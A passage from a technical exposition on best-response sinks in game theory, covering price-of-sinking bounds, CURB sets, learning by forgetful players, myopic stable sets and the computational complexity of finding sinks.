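| (P3, P4) | 48 | 148 | 196 | Agent 1 to P1, for a cost of 47 |
| (P1, P4) | 47 | 122 | 169 | Agent 2 to P2, for a cost of 120 |

With equal turns, play spends a quarter of its time at each of the sink's four profiles, so the average total cost is 182. The lowest total among all 16 profiles is 167, which makes the price of sinking about 1.09. Agent 1's first switch lowers its own cost by 1 and raises agent 2's by 30, but the later switches reverse this increase.

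If every delay is a polynomial of degree at most d, the price of sinking is at most

O(2²ᵈd²ᵈ⁺³),

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The corresponding bound for the price of anarchy, which Mirrokni quotes from earlier work, is O(2ᵈdᵈ⁺¹). Neither bound depends on the number of agents or the size of the network.

The proof uses the lemma that a switch raises the other agents' combined cost by at most d times the mover's own new cost. Suppose an agent adds r units to a road that already carries f units and has delay xʲ, where j is at most d. The delay rises by at most jr(f + r)ʲ⁻¹, so the combined cost of the agents already there rises by at most jr(f + r)ʲ, which is j times the mover's own cost on that road. When agent 1 switches to P3 in the two-agent game, the lemma bounds the increase in agent 2's cost by 2 × 46 = 92, and the actual increase is 30.

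A best response never raises the mover's own cost, so a best response by a random one of the n agents multiplies the total cost by at most 1 + d/n in expectation. When the total is above a threshold B, of the order of 2²ᵈ(d + 1)²ᵈ⁺² times the optimal total, the move multiplies it by at most 1 − 1/(2n) in expectation. The proof uses the sum of the costs each agent would have after its own best response. If this sum is less than 1/(2(d + 1)) of the current total, the expected savings outweigh the harm to others by enough to give that reduction. Otherwise, the agents could not save more by switching to their routes in the optimal routing, and Mirrokni shows that the current total must then be below B.

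In the long run, expected increases and decreases in total cost must balance. Profiles with total cost below B contribute at most B to the long-run average, and the expected increases from them are at most dB/n per step. The expected decreases from profiles above B are at least 1/(2n) of those profiles' contribution to the average, so that contribution is at most 2dB. The average total cost is therefore at most (2d + 1)B, which gives the bound.

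For linear delays, a more careful calculation gives B = 23.32 times the optimal total cost (OPT), so the price of sinking is below 70. From a starting total cost of C, O(n log(C/OPT)) random best responses are enough to bring the expected total below 70·OPT. Best-response paths to an equilibrium can be exponentially long in these games, so the total cost can become reasonably low long before play reaches an equilibrium.

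These guarantees are too loose to predict actual costs. For quadratic delays, the constants in the general proof give an upper bound on the price of sinking that exceeds 200,000, compared with a price of 1.09 in the two-agent game. The result is useful because it shows that adding agents or roads cannot make the price grow without limit.

### A good sink in a game with a bad equilibrium

In 2011, *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, showed that a sink can be much better than every Nash equilibrium, a possibility Goemans and colleagues had not examined. In their example, three players sit in a circle, and each shows heads or tails and compares their coin with the previous player's. A player who matches gets nothing. A player who shows heads against tails gets 1, and a player who shows tails against heads gets M, where M is at least 1.

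As in James Jordan's game, described earlier, the only sink is a cycle of six profiles. Here they are the profiles in which the coins are not all the same. In each, one player matches and gets 0, one gets 1 and one gets M. The total payoff is always M + 1, the highest possible, so the price of sinking is 1.

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1) and has an expected payoff of M/(M + 1), so the total expected payoff is always below 3. If M is 99, the players earn a total of 100 per step in the sink but expect only 2.97 in equilibrium. With equal turns, each player averages 33.3 in the sink, compared with 0.99 in equilibrium. Payoffs are low in equilibrium because a player is willing to randomise only if the player before them rarely shows heads. When M is 99, all three coins show tails about 97% of the time, and nobody earns anything when they do.

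The gap grows without limit as M increases, even though, as Ligett and Piliouras (2011) emphasise, the numbers of players and strategies stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, when M is at least 7, players who follow replicator dynamics approach the same cycle from almost every starting point, so the good outcome does not depend on players making short-sighted best responses.

The authors designed this game as a proof of concept, just as Goemans and colleagues designed theirs to separate the two prices. Together, the games show that an equilibrium can greatly overstate or understate how well players do in a sink, but not which error is more common.

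### Why smoothness is not enough

Many bounds on the price of anarchy come from a single inequality. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, in the definition that Konda and colleagues use, if every profile s satisfies

Σᵢ [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ μW(s) − λW(s\*),

where s\* is the profile with the highest welfare W, and μ ≥ λ ≥ 0. Each term on the left is what player i would lose by switching alone to their part in s\*. At a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so the left side is at least zero, and welfare is at least λ/μ of the optimum.

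This step fails in a sink with several profiles. Players there may gain a lot by switching to their strategy in s\*, which makes the left side negative, and the inequality can then hold even when welfare is zero.

The following game adapts the smooth 3×3 games by Konda and colleagues mentioned earlier, with λ = 1 and μ = 2. Two payoffs are −1 instead of the original −1/2, because the smoothness inequality would otherwise fail at the profiles where they occur. Each cell gives Row's payoff, Column's payoff and, in brackets, welfare.

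| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 (1) | 0, 1/2 (3/4) | 0, −1 (0) |
| M | 1/2, 0 (3/4) | 1, −2 (0) | −2, 1 (0) |
| B | −1, 0 (0) | −2, 1 (0) | 1, −2 (0) |

Smoothness guarantees a welfare of at least 1/2 in any Nash equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, Row plays T and M with probability 1/2 each, Column plays L with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2, and expected welfare is 0.7. Best responses lead to the four profiles in the lower-right block, which all have zero welfare. At each of these profiles, one player gets −2 and could get 0 by switching to T or L, their part in the best profile, but can get 1 by switching within the block, so the player never leaves it.

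The social value in this game has little to do with what the players want. Konda and colleagues obtain a guarantee by limiting the difference between each player's payoff uᵢ and the welfare W. They call a game β-arithmetically misaligned if |uᵢ(s) − W(s)| ≤ βW(s) for every player i and profile s. If β is 0, every player's payoff equals the welfare, so the game is a potential game. *Price Competition, Fluctuations, and Welfare Guarantees* (2014) notes that smoothness does give guarantees for best-response play in potential games.

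For small β, the argument starts from the fact that average welfare in a sink stays the same from one step to the next. The welfare that best responses gain at some profiles must therefore equal what they lose at others. A best response is at least as good for the mover as switching to their part in s\*. Since payoffs stay close to welfare, it must also be nearly as good for the group. So on average, switches to s\* would raise welfare by very little, and the smoothness inequality can be applied after all. If best responses are unique, average welfare in every sink is at least

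(λ − 4βn)/μ

of the optimum. Here λ and μ are smoothness constants for the version of the game in which everyone's payoff is W.

One application is a team of robots that monitor wildlife. Each robot chooses which areas to cover, and the team wants to cover the most valuable ones, but the robots have different estimates of each area's value. Here λ = 1 and μ = 2, so robots with perfect estimates would achieve at least half of the optimum. With ten robots, the guarantee falls to 30% of the optimum at β = 1% and disappears at β = 2.5%.

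The bound is looser than necessary. The mover's payoff after a best response differs from welfare by at most βW(s\*), and so does the payoff from switching to s\*. Comparing these two payoffs replaces 4βn with 2βn, which raises the guarantee to 40% for ten robots at β = 1%. Konda and colleagues also derive a bound from the ratio of payoffs to welfare. That bound stays above zero for any fixed number of players and β below 1. All these guarantees still weaken as the number of players grows, because the proofs assume that every player's payoff is wrong by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction.

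### How much depends on the revision rule

The value of a sink depends on an assumption about who moves and how often. Biggar and Shames point out that the graph determines which profiles are played a positive share of the time, but not how large those shares are. They see no generally accepted way to assign probabilities to the arrows, and compare this to the difficulty of assigning numerical payoffs. Goemans and colleagues give players equal turns partly because they see no obvious way to justify any other choice.

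This objection does not affect the two most extreme examples, because social value is the same at every profile in the sink. It is 2 in the game with irresponsible agents and M + 1 in the three-player coin game. The share of time spent at each profile makes very little difference in the routing game. If agent 1 gets a share p of the turns, the average total cost is 181.5 + p, which lies between 181.5 and 182.5.

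In other games, the assumption about how often each player gets a turn matters a great deal. Suppose we add a bystander to Matching Pennies who makes no choices and receives 100 whenever the coins match. Even's and Odd's payoffs cancel out, so the social value is 100 when the coins match and 0 when they differ. With equal turns, the coins match half the time and the price of sinking is 2. If Odd gets nine turns in ten, Odd breaks up each match quickly and Even is slow to restore it, so the coins match only 10% of the time and the price of sinking is 10.

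Some upper bounds extend to unequal turns. In a valid-utility game, let q be the smallest share of turns that any agent gets. The proof above then gives V ≥ q(OPT − V), so the price of sinking is at most 1 + 1/q. With equal turns, q = 1/n, which gives the original bound of n + 1.

Mirrokni mentions another definition that needs no probabilities, in which the value of a sink is the social value of its worst profile. An upper bound on the resulting price of sinking holds for every rule that produces the same sinks, but it is harder to prove. The definition can also be very pessimistic. It raises the price only from 1.09 to 1.17 in the routing game, but makes it infinite in the game with the bystander, no matter how rarely the coins differ.

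*Price Competition, Fluctuations, and Welfare Guarantees* studies markets in which prices keep changing, and measures the welfare lost per step of the process instead of analysing a long-run distribution. Such a measure can include the steps before play reaches a sink, which the price of sinking leaves out.

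## How sinks differ from CURB sets and other closed sets

CURB ("closed under rational behavior") sets are the best known of the older closed sets. Basu and Weibull introduced them in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior* (1991). A CURB set gives each player a list of strategies that contains all of that player's best responses to any belief that the others will keep to their lists.

### What a CURB set is

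Let Xᵢ be a non-empty set of pure strategies for player i, and let X = X₁ × … × Xₙ be the set of all profiles that combine them. A belief over X assigns each opponent a probability distribution over that opponent's strategies in X. Write βᵢ(X) for the set of player i's pure strategies that are a best response to at least one such belief. X is a CURB set if

βᵢ(X) ⊆ Xᵢ for every player i.

A CURB set is minimal if it contains no smaller CURB set. Every finite game has at least one minimal CURB set. The full set of strategy profiles is a CURB set, and if it is not minimal, we can keep choosing a smaller CURB set inside the last one until we reach a minimal one. This takes finitely many steps because the game is finite. Basu and Weibull also prove existence for infinite games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs.

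Every strategy in a minimal CURB set is a best response to some belief over the set. If one were not, we could delete it and still have a CURB set, because the smaller set would allow fewer beliefs and therefore no new best responses. The original set would then not be minimal.

A strict pure equilibrium is a CURB set with a single profile, and Basu and Weibull present minimal CURB sets as the closest equivalent for games with no strict equilibrium. They were concerned about mixed equilibria, in which players are indifferent between several strategies and a small change in beliefs can make another strategy better. In one of their examples, Row never plays its third strategy in the game's only equilibrium, where Column plays left with probability 1/4. If Row thinks this probability is above 1/3, the third strategy is Row's only best response. The only CURB set in this game is the whole game,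 so it includes Row's third strategy.

Every CURB set X contains the support of some Nash equilibrium. If the players are restricted to X, the resulting game has an equilibrium, possibly mixed, by Nash's theorem. Each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response among those in X. Since X contains all best responses to beliefs over X, no strategy outside X does better, so the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

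To find the smallest CURB set that contains a given strategy, we can start with that strategy and keep adding best responses to beliefs over the strategies collected so far. Benisch, Davis and Sandholm (2014) use this procedure in *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* to find all the minimal CURB sets of a two-player game in polynomial time. Checking whether a strategy is a best response to some belief is a linear problem when there is one opponent, but with two opponents the constraints become quadratic because they include products of the opponents' probabilities.

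### Every CURB set contains a sink

A CURB set is a product set, so it contains every combination of the strategies it includes for each player, whereas a best-response sink can leave some combinations out. A CURB set must also contain the best responses to all mixed beliefs over its strategies, while a sink only has to contain the best responses to its own profiles.

Both differences make CURB sets harder to leave, so every CURB set contains at least one best-response sink. Suppose the current profile s is in a CURB set X and player i switches to a best response a. Then a is a best response to the belief that the others will certainly play s₋ᵢ, which is one of the beliefs over X, so a must be in Xᵢ. Since X contains every combination of its strategies, the new profile (a, s₋ᵢ) is also in X. So no arrow of the best-response graph leaves X, and every non-empty closed set contains a sink. The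 proof also works when players may switch between equally good best responses.

Two different minimal CURB sets cannot have a profile in common. If they did, both would contain all best responses to beliefs over their overlap. The overlap would then be a smaller CURB set inside at least one of them, so that set would not be minimal. A game therefore has at least as many best-response sinks as minimal CURB sets. Benisch and colleagues point out that minimal CURB sets in a two-player game cannot even share a strategy, since both would have to contain the other player's best responses to it.

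A CURB set must be a product of strategy sets, so it can include profiles that a sink excludes. In Shapley's game, the sink is the cycle of six profiles in which one player beats the other. It uses every strategy but excludes the three ties. Any CURB set must contain at least one of Row's strategies, say rock. It must then contain each successive best response: paper for Column, scissors for Row, rock for Column, paper for Row and scissors for Column. Starting from scissors or paper gives the same result, so the only CURB set is the whole game, including the ties.

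The difference in size grows with the length of the cycle. In a two-player game with unique best responses, a sink of 2k profiles uses k strategies of each player, so any CURB set that contains the sink has at least k² profiles. For k = 50, the sink has 100 profiles and the CURB set has at least 2,500.

### A safe option that best responses ignore

The requirement about mixed beliefs can rule out a sink altogether. The following game is the 3×3 game from the comparison of revision rules, except that Column gets 2 instead of 1 from R when Row plays T or M.

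| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| M | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| B | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 2, 2 |

R gives Column a payoff of 2 whatever Row does. When Column can see Row's strategy, it can still get 3 by playing C against T and L against M, so the four profiles in the upper-left block remain a best-response sink.

However, the block is not a CURB set. If Column thinks T and M are equally likely, L and C each have an expected payoff of 1.5, so the best response is R. Row's best response to R is B, so the smallest CURB set containing the block is the whole game. The only other CURB set is the equilibrium (B, R), which is therefore the only minimal one.

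This equilibrium is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. Column will choose L only if M is at least 2/3 likely, and C only if T is at least 2/3 likely. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so Column never mixes L and C in equilibrium. If Column played L but not C, Row would prefer T to M and never play M, so Column would have no reason to play L. The same argument rules out playing C without L. Column must therefore play R, and Row then plays B. A best-response sink can thus consist entirely of strategies that no Nash equilibrium uses, which is impossible for a CURB set.

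Let x again be Column's payoff from R against T or M. As in the earlier table, best responses to the current profile stay in the block if x is below 3, and better responses stay in it if x is below 0. Best responses to mixed beliefs stay in it if x is below 1.5, because against any mixture of T and M, at least one of L and C gives Column an expected payoff of at least 1.5. In the original game x was 1, so the block was a minimal CURB set, but players who accept any improvement could still leave it.

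The converse does hold in strict games, where any product set that no better response leaves is a CURB set. Let X be such a set, and let b be a strategy of player i outside it. Against every combination of the others' strategies in X, b gives player i a lower payoff than each of player i's strategies in X. Otherwise, player i could gain by switching from one of those strategies to b, and that better response would leave X. So b also has a lower expected payoff under any belief over X and is never a best response to such a belief.

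Mixed beliefs can also force separate sinks into the same CURB set. In the café game, Column gets 3 for sitting apart from Row in the same café, 2 for sharing a table, and 0 for sitting in the other café. If that 0 is raised to 2.75, a Column player who knows Row's table still does best at the other table in the same café, so both four-profile sinks remain. But if Column knows only which café Row is in and thinks both tables equally likely, joining Row has an expected payoff of 2.5, so the other café is better. Row would then want to follow Column there. The smallest CURB set containing either sink therefore contains all 16 profiles of the game.

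### What players remember

Whether sinks or CURB sets describe play better depends on the information players respond to. In the game with the safe option, Column follows the cycle by responding to Row's current strategy. But a Column player who has seen Row play both T and M, and doesn't know which comes next, has good reason to choose R.

*Learning by Forgetful Players* (Hurkens, 1994) turns this idea into a learning process. In each period, all players choose at the same time and remember only the last K profiles. Each player forms a belief about each opponent that gives weight only to strategies the opponent used in those K periods, then plays a best response to these beliefs. Different people may form different beliefs from the same history, and every best response to every such belief has positive probability.

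Sampling can produce such beliefs. For each opponent, a player hears about choices drawn at random, with replacement, from the last K periods, and takes each choice's share of the sample as the probability that the opponent will play it. In the 3×3 game, a Column player who hears about one T and one M will choose R. If Row played T in half of the remembered periods and M in the other half, a sample of two contains one of each half the time. Hurkens notes that large enough samples suffice for the results below in generic games, but that in other games the process may need a wider range of beliefs than samples of a fixed size can produce.

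Hurkens proves that if K is large enough, play ends in a minimal CURB set with probability 1. Each minimal CURB set also contains exactly one recurrent class of the process, whose states are histories of length K rather than single profiles. The proof constructs a route from any history into a minimal CURB set:

1. Start with the strategies in one profile. While the collected strategies do not form a CURB set, at least one player has a best response outside it and may play it. Each such step adds at least one new strategy, so after at most Σ|Sᵢ| − n + 1 profiles the collection is a CURB set, where |Sᵢ| is the number of player i's strategies.
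2. This set contains a minimal CURB set C. Every strategy in C is a best response to some belief over C, so the players may next play a series of profiles that uses all of C's strategies. This takes at most m periods, where m is the largest number of strategies that any player has.
3. The players may keep playing strategies from C until they have forgotten all others. No belief they can then form has a best response outside C.

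A memory of K = Σ|Sᵢ| − n + 1 + m periods is enough for this route. For the 3×3 game, this is 6 − 2 + 1 + 3 = 8. Since the route has positive probability from every history, play eventually follows it.

Every CURB set contains the strategies of some Nash equilibrium, so if a game's only Nash equilibrium is strict, it is also the only minimal CURB set. Forgetful players with a long enough memory are therefore certain to reach it. In the 3×3 game, these players always end at (B, R), while players who respond to the current profile may cycle through the upper-left block forever.

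The memory must not be too short, as an example by Hurkens shows.

| | a | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| T | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| M | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |

The only minimal CURB set is the equilibrium (A, a). If players take turns responding to the current profile, the game also has a sink of six profiles that uses each player's other three strategies. Suppose both players remember two periods and neither A nor a appears in their memory. Row has seen at most two of l, c and r, so Row believes one of them has probability at least 1/2. The best response to that strategy has an expected payoff of at least 2.5, compared with 2 from A. The same is true of Column, so neither player ever plays the equilibrium strategy.

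With a memory of three periods, Row may have seen l, c and r once each. If Row believes they are equally likely, T, M and B each have an expected payoff of 5/3, and A becomes the best response. The general bound for this game is 11 periods, but Hurkens does not claim that this many are necessary.

Inside a minimal CURB set, players with a long enough memory keep returning to every profile. In Shapley's game, this includes the ties, where both players choose the same action. Players who move in turns never return to a tie after leaving it. But when players choose simultaneously, they may respond to different parts of the past and sometimes pick the same action.

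### Samples that are too complete

Young's players sample k of the last m plays without replacement, so their beliefs must match what they sampled more closely than in Hurkens's process. According to Bokrantz, Young proves that play settles into a pure equilibrium if the game is weakly acyclic and k is small enough relative to m. With such small samples, one player may see only recent plays while another sees only older ones, so one can change strategy while the other does not.

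Bokrantz gives an example in which play can fail to reach a minimal CURB set if k = m. Two people meet repeatedly, and each either yields or refuses. If only one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise both get nothing. The game has two strict equilibria, and each is a minimal CURB set. Suppose that in every remembered period the two either both yielded or both refused. Each then sees the same record of the other's behaviour, and because the game is symmetric, both have the same best response. This best response is unique, because a player would be indifferent only if the share of refusals were irrational, which is impossible in a finite record. They therefore make the same choice in every period and never coordinate.

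Young's convergence result also needs weak acyclicity. Bokrantz reports that Young constructed a two-player game with a best-response cycle of length twelve in which play can fail to converge if the initial memory contains no equilibrium strategies. Hurkens's result needs no such restriction, because his players can form a much wider range of beliefs from the same memory.

Foresight, like memory, can take us from sinks to CURB sets. Hurkens also considers a population that includes people with various degrees of foresight. Some respond to what best responders will do next, others respond to those people, and so on. If every level of such reasoning is present, a memory of a single period is enough for play to end in a minimal CURB set, because these players can work out the steps that others would have to learn from experience.

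Players also need to observe each other's strategies, but in games with several stages they often observe only the moves actually made. Hurkens gives an example in which player 1 combines observations from two different rounds and concludes that player 2 may have used a strategy that player 2 never played. Player 1's best response to that strategy lies outside the minimal CURB set, so play can leave the set.

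CURB sets can also be justified without any learning process. *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets* (2016) considers players who choose once, based on their beliefs about what the others believe and do. Roughly, a set of strategies is epistemically robust if it contains every best response of players who are sufficiently confident that the others will also play best responses from within the set. All such sets are CURB sets, and every minimal CURB set is epistemically robust. A sink such as the six-profile cycle in Shapley's game has no comparable justification, because players who choose once have no current profile to respond to.

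This generality can make CURB sets too large to be informative. When Benisch and colleagues tested their algorithms on commonly studied games, most had minimal CURB sets that were either very small or very large. If players move in turn and see the current profile, the sink is at least as precise as any CURB set that contains it, and it may be a cycle that no minimal CURB set contains.

### Beliefs about several opponents

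With three or more players, the definition of a CURB set depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Basu and Weibull assume independent beliefs. *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets* allows correlated beliefs, which makes its definition more demanding.

Suppose that a bettor must choose one of three bets on a game of Matching Pennies between Even and Odd before seeing the coins. A bet on two heads pays 5 if both coins show heads and nothing otherwise, and a bet on two tails works the same way. A bet on a match pays 3 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the bettor thinks that each coin is fair and independent of the other, the bet on a match has an expected payoff of 1, and each of the other bets has an expected payoff of 1.25. Nor is the bet on a match a best response to any other belief that treats the coins as independent. But it is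 the best response if the bettor thinks that the coins always match, with heads and tails equally likely, because it then pays 3 and each of the other bets has an expected payoff of 2.5.

The minimal CURB set therefore includes the bet on a match only if correlated beliefs are allowed. Best responses to pure profiles never lead to this bet, so the best-response sink excludes it under either definition. Hurkens shows that when players may hold correlated beliefs, his learning process leads to the minimal sets under the more demanding definition. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called these sets primitive formations.

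### Smaller and larger product sets

Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet introduced persistent retracts in 1984. A retract is a product set of mixed strategies, and it absorbs nearby beliefs if it contains at least one best response to every belief close to the set. A persistent retract is a minimal retract with this property. CURB sets are also product sets, but they must contain all best responses, and only to beliefs over the set itself.

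Ties show the difference. In the following game, which Hurkens uses, both players get 1 unless Row plays B and Column plays R.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Column plays L, Row is indifferent between T and B, so a CURB set that contains L must contain both. Likewise, Column is indifferent between L and R if Row plays T, so the only CURB set is the whole game. The profile (T, L) alone is a persistent retract, because T is better for Row if Row thinks there is any chance of R, and L is better for Column if Column thinks there is any chance of B.

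If players take turns and may switch between equally good responses, the sink consists of the three profiles other than (B, R). Neither player knowingly moves to (B, R), because the payoff there is zero. In Hurkens's process, however, Row may choose B in the same period that Column chooses R, so (B, R) also keeps recurring.

Sets closed under weakly better replies are usually larger than CURB sets. They contain every strategy that does at least as well as a player's current strategy, pure or mixed, when everyone is playing within the set. Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, found that these are the product sets of mixed strategies that are stable under certain evolutionary processes.

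According to Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, every minimal set closed under weakly better replies contains a minimal CURB set, and every minimal CURB set contains a persistent retract. They illustrate the first relation with a version of Matching Pennies in which the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0. Each player also has a third strategy that always gives them a small amount ε, between 0 and 2. If one player uses it, the other gets 2ε from showing either heads or tails.

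Choosing heads or tails by a fair coin toss has a higher expected payoff than the third strategy whatever the other player does, so the third strategy is not a best response to any belief. The minimal CURB set and the best-response sink therefore both consist of the four profiles in which each player chooses heads or tails. But a losing player gets 0 and can improve by switching to the third strategy, so the better-response sink contains eight profiles, all except the one in which both players use the third strategy. The smallest set closed under weakly better replies is a product set, so it contains all nine.

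### Absorbing sets in bargaining and social choice

The idea of a sink appeared earlier in the study of bargaining and coalitions. *An Admissible Set Occurring in Various Bargaining Situations* (Kalai and Schmeidler, 1977) starts with a set of possible outcomes and a relation that specifies which outcomes can directly replace which others. An outcome belongs to the admissible set if it can be reached from every outcome reachable from it. When the outcomes are the profiles of a finite game and the relation consists of better responses, the admissible set contains exactly the profiles in better-response sinks.

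Prakash Shenoy's *A dynamic solution concept for abstract games* cites this work and treats each absorbing set separately. In a finite game, Shenoy's elementary dynamic solution is the same as a sink. His dynamic solution is the union of all elementary dynamic solutions, so it equals the admissible set.

Other authors extended the idea from finite sets of outcomes to learning and evolution. Gilboa and Samet (1991), in *Absorbent Stable Sets*, proposed a set-valued solution for a general class of dynamic processes and proved that it exists. Gilboa and Matsui, in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, defined cyclically stable sets, which consist of distributions of strategies in a population rather than pure profiles. Each member of a cyclically stable set is accessible from every other, as in a sink, and at least one such set always exists.

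### The myopic stable set

Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2018), in *The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments*, bring many of these settings together. Their model specifies which individuals or groups can move from one state to another, and a group moves only if every member gains immediately. When the number of states is finite, a set M is a myopic stable set if it satisfies three conditions:

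- No individual or group that is able to move from a state in M to a state outside it would gain by doing so.
- From every state outside M, some sequence of such improving moves leads into M.
- No smaller set satisfies both of these conditions.

Demuynck and colleagues prove that every finite environment has exactly one myopic stable set. It is the union of what they call closed cycles, and they use "sink" only for a closed cycle with a single state. In a finite game where only one player moves at a time, the closed cycles are the better-response sinks, so the myopic stable set is their union.

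The union of the better-response sinks is the smallest set that satisfies both conditions. It satisfies the first because no better response leaves a sink, and the second because a path leads from every profile to some sink. Any other set M that satisfies both must contain at least one profile from each sink, since play that starts in a sink stays there and cannot reach M anywhere else. M must then contain all of each sink, because better responses lead from that profile to every other profile in the sink and cannot leave M.

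Demuynck and colleagues show that the myopic stable set consists of all the profiles that recur under better-response play, because sinks are recurrent classes. Different profiles can recur under best-response play. In the 3×3 game with the safe option, the myopic stable set contains only (B, R), because Column can improve by switching to R when it is losing. But the best-response graph has a second sink of four profiles.

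Taking the union loses some information. In the original café game, the myopic stable set contains the eight profiles in which both players are in the same café, but it does not show that play in one café never moves to the other. Predicting what happens from a given start requires that fact.

In an older concept, the stable set of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, no improving move leads from one member to another, and a single improving move leads into the set from every state outside it. Matching Pennies has two such sets, one containing the two profiles in which the coins match and the other containing the two in which they differ. Play leaves either set as soon as the losing player gets a turn, so neither describes where best-response play stays. The myopic stable set contains all four profiles.

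The result also depends on which players can move together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with individual moves, the myopic stable set contains only mutual defection. If the two players can also make a joint move that benefits both, they can go from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Either player then gains by defecting alone, and the other responds by defecting too, which returns them to mutual defection. All four profiles now belong to the myopic stable set, and play doesn't settle at any of them.

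## How hard it is to find a sink

Finding the sinks of a game is easy if every payoff is listed, but it can be practically impossible if the game is given as a short set of rules. A list of payoffs is at least as long as the number of profiles, while a page of rules can define more profiles than any computer could visit.

### When every payoff is listed

The payoff table for a game with n players and m strategies each contains n payoffs for each of the mⁿ profiles. An algorithm could build the whole better-response graph and then search it, but the graph can have far more arrows than the table has payoffs. For two players with 1,000 strategies each, the table has two million payoffs and the graph has 999 million arrows if there are no ties.

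Most of these arrows are not needed to find the sinks. The method in *Swim till You Sink* fixes the strategies of all players but one, sorts that player's strategies by payoff, and keeps only the arrow from each strategy to the next better one. In row T of the 3×3 game first used to compare revision rules, Column gets 0 from L, 1 from R and 3 from C. The method keeps the arrows from L to R and from R to C, and drops the one from L to C. Play can still get from L to C through R, so each profile can reach the same profiles as before and the sinks do not change.

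If players may also switch between equally good strategies, the method links tied profiles in a loop and gives one of them a second arrow to a profile with the next higher payoff. Each profile therefore has at most two outgoing arrows per player. In the game without ties where each player has 1,000 strategies, just under two million arrows remain.

A standard depth-first search then groups the profiles into strongly connected components, in time proportional to the number of profiles and arrows. One more pass over the arrows marks every component that an arrow leaves, and the unmarked components are the sinks. Biggar and Shames give the total running time as O(nmⁿ log m). Reading the payoffs takes nmⁿ steps, so sorting adds only the factor log m. Finding best-response sinks doesn't require sorting, because only the highest payoff in each list matters.

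The algorithm is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. A game with 30 players and two strategies per player has over a billion strategy profiles and 32 billion payoffs.

### When short rules describe the game

A map, a delay formula for each road and each driver's route options are enough to describe a routing game with thirty drivers, so nobody would list its 32 billion payoffs. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, point out that finding a pure equilibrium is a serious computational problem only for games described in this compact way, because if the payoffs are listed in full, an algorithm can check the whole table.

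An algorithm for finding a sink is fast if its number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the game's description.

- A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check.
- A problem is PSPACE-complete if it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and a fast algorithm for it would give one for every other problem of that kind.
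- A problem is PLS-complete if it is as hard as any search for a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change improves, when each improvement is quick to find.

Nobody has proved that these problems have no fast algorithms, but most computer scientists believe that they have none.

Mirrokni and Skopalik ask three questions about a game: whether a given profile is in a sink, whether some sink has more than one profile, and whether there is a pure equilibrium. Their paper combines new proofs with earlier results to give these answers:

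| Class of game | Is this profile in a sink? | Is there a sink with several profiles? | Is there a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with players of different weights | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Congestion games with different delays for different players | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Valid-utility games | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
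| Markets in which each buyer seeks a set of sellers | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Anonymous games with a fixed number of strategies | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Easy |

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and how many others choose each strategy. A fast algorithm can decide whether such a game has a pure equilibrium, but there is probably no fast algorithm for deciding whether play that leaves a given profile can always return to it.

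This line of research began with *The complexity of game dynamics* (Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2008), which showed that the first question is PSPACE-hard for graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours in a network, and for a model of internet routing. The internet's networks choose routes through the Border Gateway Protocol, which works much like best-response play. According to the lecture slides *15 Games*, deciding whether a set of routing preferences allows a stable outcome is NP-complete, and deciding whether the routes can oscillate is PSPACE-complete.

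The first question needs only a modest amount of memory because a profile s is in a sink exactly when every profile reachable from s can reach s. An algorithm can check each profile in turn and reuse the same memory. To check whether play can get from s to t in at most 2ᵏ moves, it tries every profile as a halfway point and checks whether each half of the route can be completed in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ moves. These checks are nested only k deep. With thirty players and two strategies each, k = 30 is enough, so the algorithm stores about thirty halfway points at a time, although it may run for an extremely long time.

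### A cycle that stops when a clause is true

Mirrokni and Skopalik build a market game from a logical formula to show why pure equilibria can be hard to find. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. The game has a player for each variable, who chooses true or false and gets the same payoff either way.

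Each clause also has two players, C and K, who compete for prizes. C can claim either prizes a and b together, worth 305 and 8, or prize c, worth 310. K can claim either a alone or b together with three bonuses of 100 each. K has priority for a, and C has priority for b. A variable's player takes one of the bonuses if their choice makes the clause true.

If the clause is false, all three bonuses are available and the two players cycle:

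| C claims | K claims | Payoff to C | Payoff to K | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | 8 | 305 | C to c, for 310 |
| c | a | 310 | 305 | K to b and bonuses, for 308 |
| c | b and bonuses | 310 | 308 | C to a and b, for 313 |
| a and b | b and bonuses | 313 | 300 | K to a, for 305 |

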